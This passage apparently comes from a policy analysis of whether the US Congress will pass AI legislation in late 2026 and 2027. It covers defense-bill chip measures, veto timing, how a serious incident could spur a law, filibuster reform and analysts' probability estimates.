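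Mandatory testing would be harder to attach to the defense bill. Republicans wrote important parts of the three chip measures, and Democrats such as Warren supported all of them, but testing lacks that bipartisan support. By custom, the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees usually have to accept an outside measure before it goes into the bill, which would give Cruz a say on testing even after he loses the Commerce chair. The next defense bill will probably reach Trump in late 2027, which would at least fit Schumer's plan for committees to draft AI rules by the summer.

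### The last weeks of the old Congress

Cruz did not rule out a committee vote on an AI safety bill before January. Republicans, who still control both chambers, could insist on a ceiling. The jobs bill Trump signed on 3 December shows that this Congress can still pass bipartisan legislation.

Democrats can wait, but those who think a catastrophe is close might prefer an imperfect law now. In September some House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Congress has still not passed any.

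Trump could also block a bill that reached him after 22 December by not signing it. His ten days to act would run past the end of this Congress on 3 January, so Congress would have no chance to override him. The cutoff would be earlier if Congress adjourned for good before 3 January. To reach him in time, an unpublished draft would have to get through a committee and both chambers in about two weeks, which is very unlikely.

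### After a serious incident

Ed Mills, the Raymond James analyst, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. Congress can act quickly when frightened. It passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Senate vote was 98 to 1.

The hacking incidents of summer 2026 alarmed Congress, but most people never felt their effects, and they were not enough to produce a law. A series of outages in November was more visible, hitting Microsoft, CNN, the Federal Aviation Administration and others. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said investigators had found no cyberattack or coordinated operation by a foreign state, Giella reported. Vice President JD Vance said, "We don't see a crisis coming down," though he thought the government should prepare for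 everything.

An incident is therefore most likely to produce a law if the harm is obvious and investigators can quickly connect it to an AI model. If attackers shut down several hospitals in March, but nobody could show until July that they had used a frontier model, much of the political pressure might have passed. Better incident reporting would shorten that delay, which is another reason to pass a reporting rule first.

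The kind of incident would also affect the law. An attempted biological attack would help the narrow bill Cruz described, while a hacking disaster would help senators who want broader testing. Trump might respond to either with an executive order, since he says he already has enough power. If Congress acted, it would probably use a bill that was already written. The July FRONTIER Act is the most complete general bill, so its ceiling on state laws could pass quickly along with its audits and emergency orders.

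### Changing the Senate's rules

At the November news conference that Popli described, Van Hollen said he wants "a Senate that's equal to the AI age". Inquisitr's *Van Hollen pushes filibuster reform with 6 public backers to Schumer's 16* (2026) reports that he favors a "talking filibuster", which would require opponents of a bill to keep speaking on the floor to block it. Today they can block a bill without making a speech.

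He was cautious about timing, calling the change "not a day one issue," and wanted Democrats to discuss how much Republican obstruction would justify it. According to Mesa, in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, he wrote in a letter to colleagues that they should first try to win over at least four Republicans. Mesa also reported that Van Hollen wanted the filibuster gone, but the letter suggests a milder position, since in it he opposed turning the Senate into a second House and defended extended debate.

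Democrats would need 51 votes to change how the rule works by setting a new precedent on the Senate floor, so they could lose five of their 56 members and still succeed. In January 2022, 48 senators, including Schumer, voted for a talking filibuster on voting rights, and the two Democrats who defeated it have since left the Senate.

There is no evidence that 51 senators would vote for a change now. Schumer says the caucus should decide and has not committed himself. Andy Kim warned that a change "can be very much a double-edged sword" and wants to try other routes first. Markey is more open to it. Several new senators, including Adam Hamilton of Kansas and James Talarico of Texas, are moderates from Republican-leaning states and may not want an early fight over procedure.

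The veto also makes ending the filibuster less useful. Democrats could send Trump a strict testing bill without any Republican votes, but they would need eleven Republicans to override his veto. Ending the filibuster would also make it easier for the next Republican majority to repeal Democrats' laws. A weaker filibuster would be more immediately useful for creating a select committee on AI, because that resolution doesn't go to the president.

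Jeff Merkley and Steve Daines, a retiring Montana Republican, have a smaller plan. It keeps the 60-vote threshold for most bills but would let bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority. It would also cut the time senators can spend on a bill after voting to end debate from 30 hours to 12. When opponents force that process twice, the saving would be:

(2 × 30) − (2 × 12) = 36 hours

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill might qualify for the simple majority, depending on how the plan defines "bipartisan". But the plan needs 67 votes, and its sponsors want to hold the vote before Daines, their Republican co-sponsor, leaves in January. The current Senate has 47 Democrats, so they need 20 Republicans. In the new Senate they would need only 11. Van Hollen urged Democrats to support the plan.

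### What analysts expect

Steinhauser, the only person to give a percentage, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass at up to 65 percent. Marketplace reported that he expects a bargain in which Trump keeps Huang at Nvidia and Congress gets more control over chip sales. His advocacy group wants AI legislation, and he gave no calculation for his estimate. But Scott's approval is a good reason to think the chance is at least that high.

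The 65 percent does not apply to mandatory testing, a duty of care or any other rule for frontier developers. Reuters reporters judged that any AI legislation would face "steep odds" under Trump. In the same article, Ed Mills of Raymond James said the probability was "much higher than people anticipate", citing a possible crisis and the bills Congress must pass each year. Raymond James advises investors, who want early warning of even unlikely rules. The two judgments are compatible. If most people expected a 5 percent chance and the real figure were 20 percent, both would be right.
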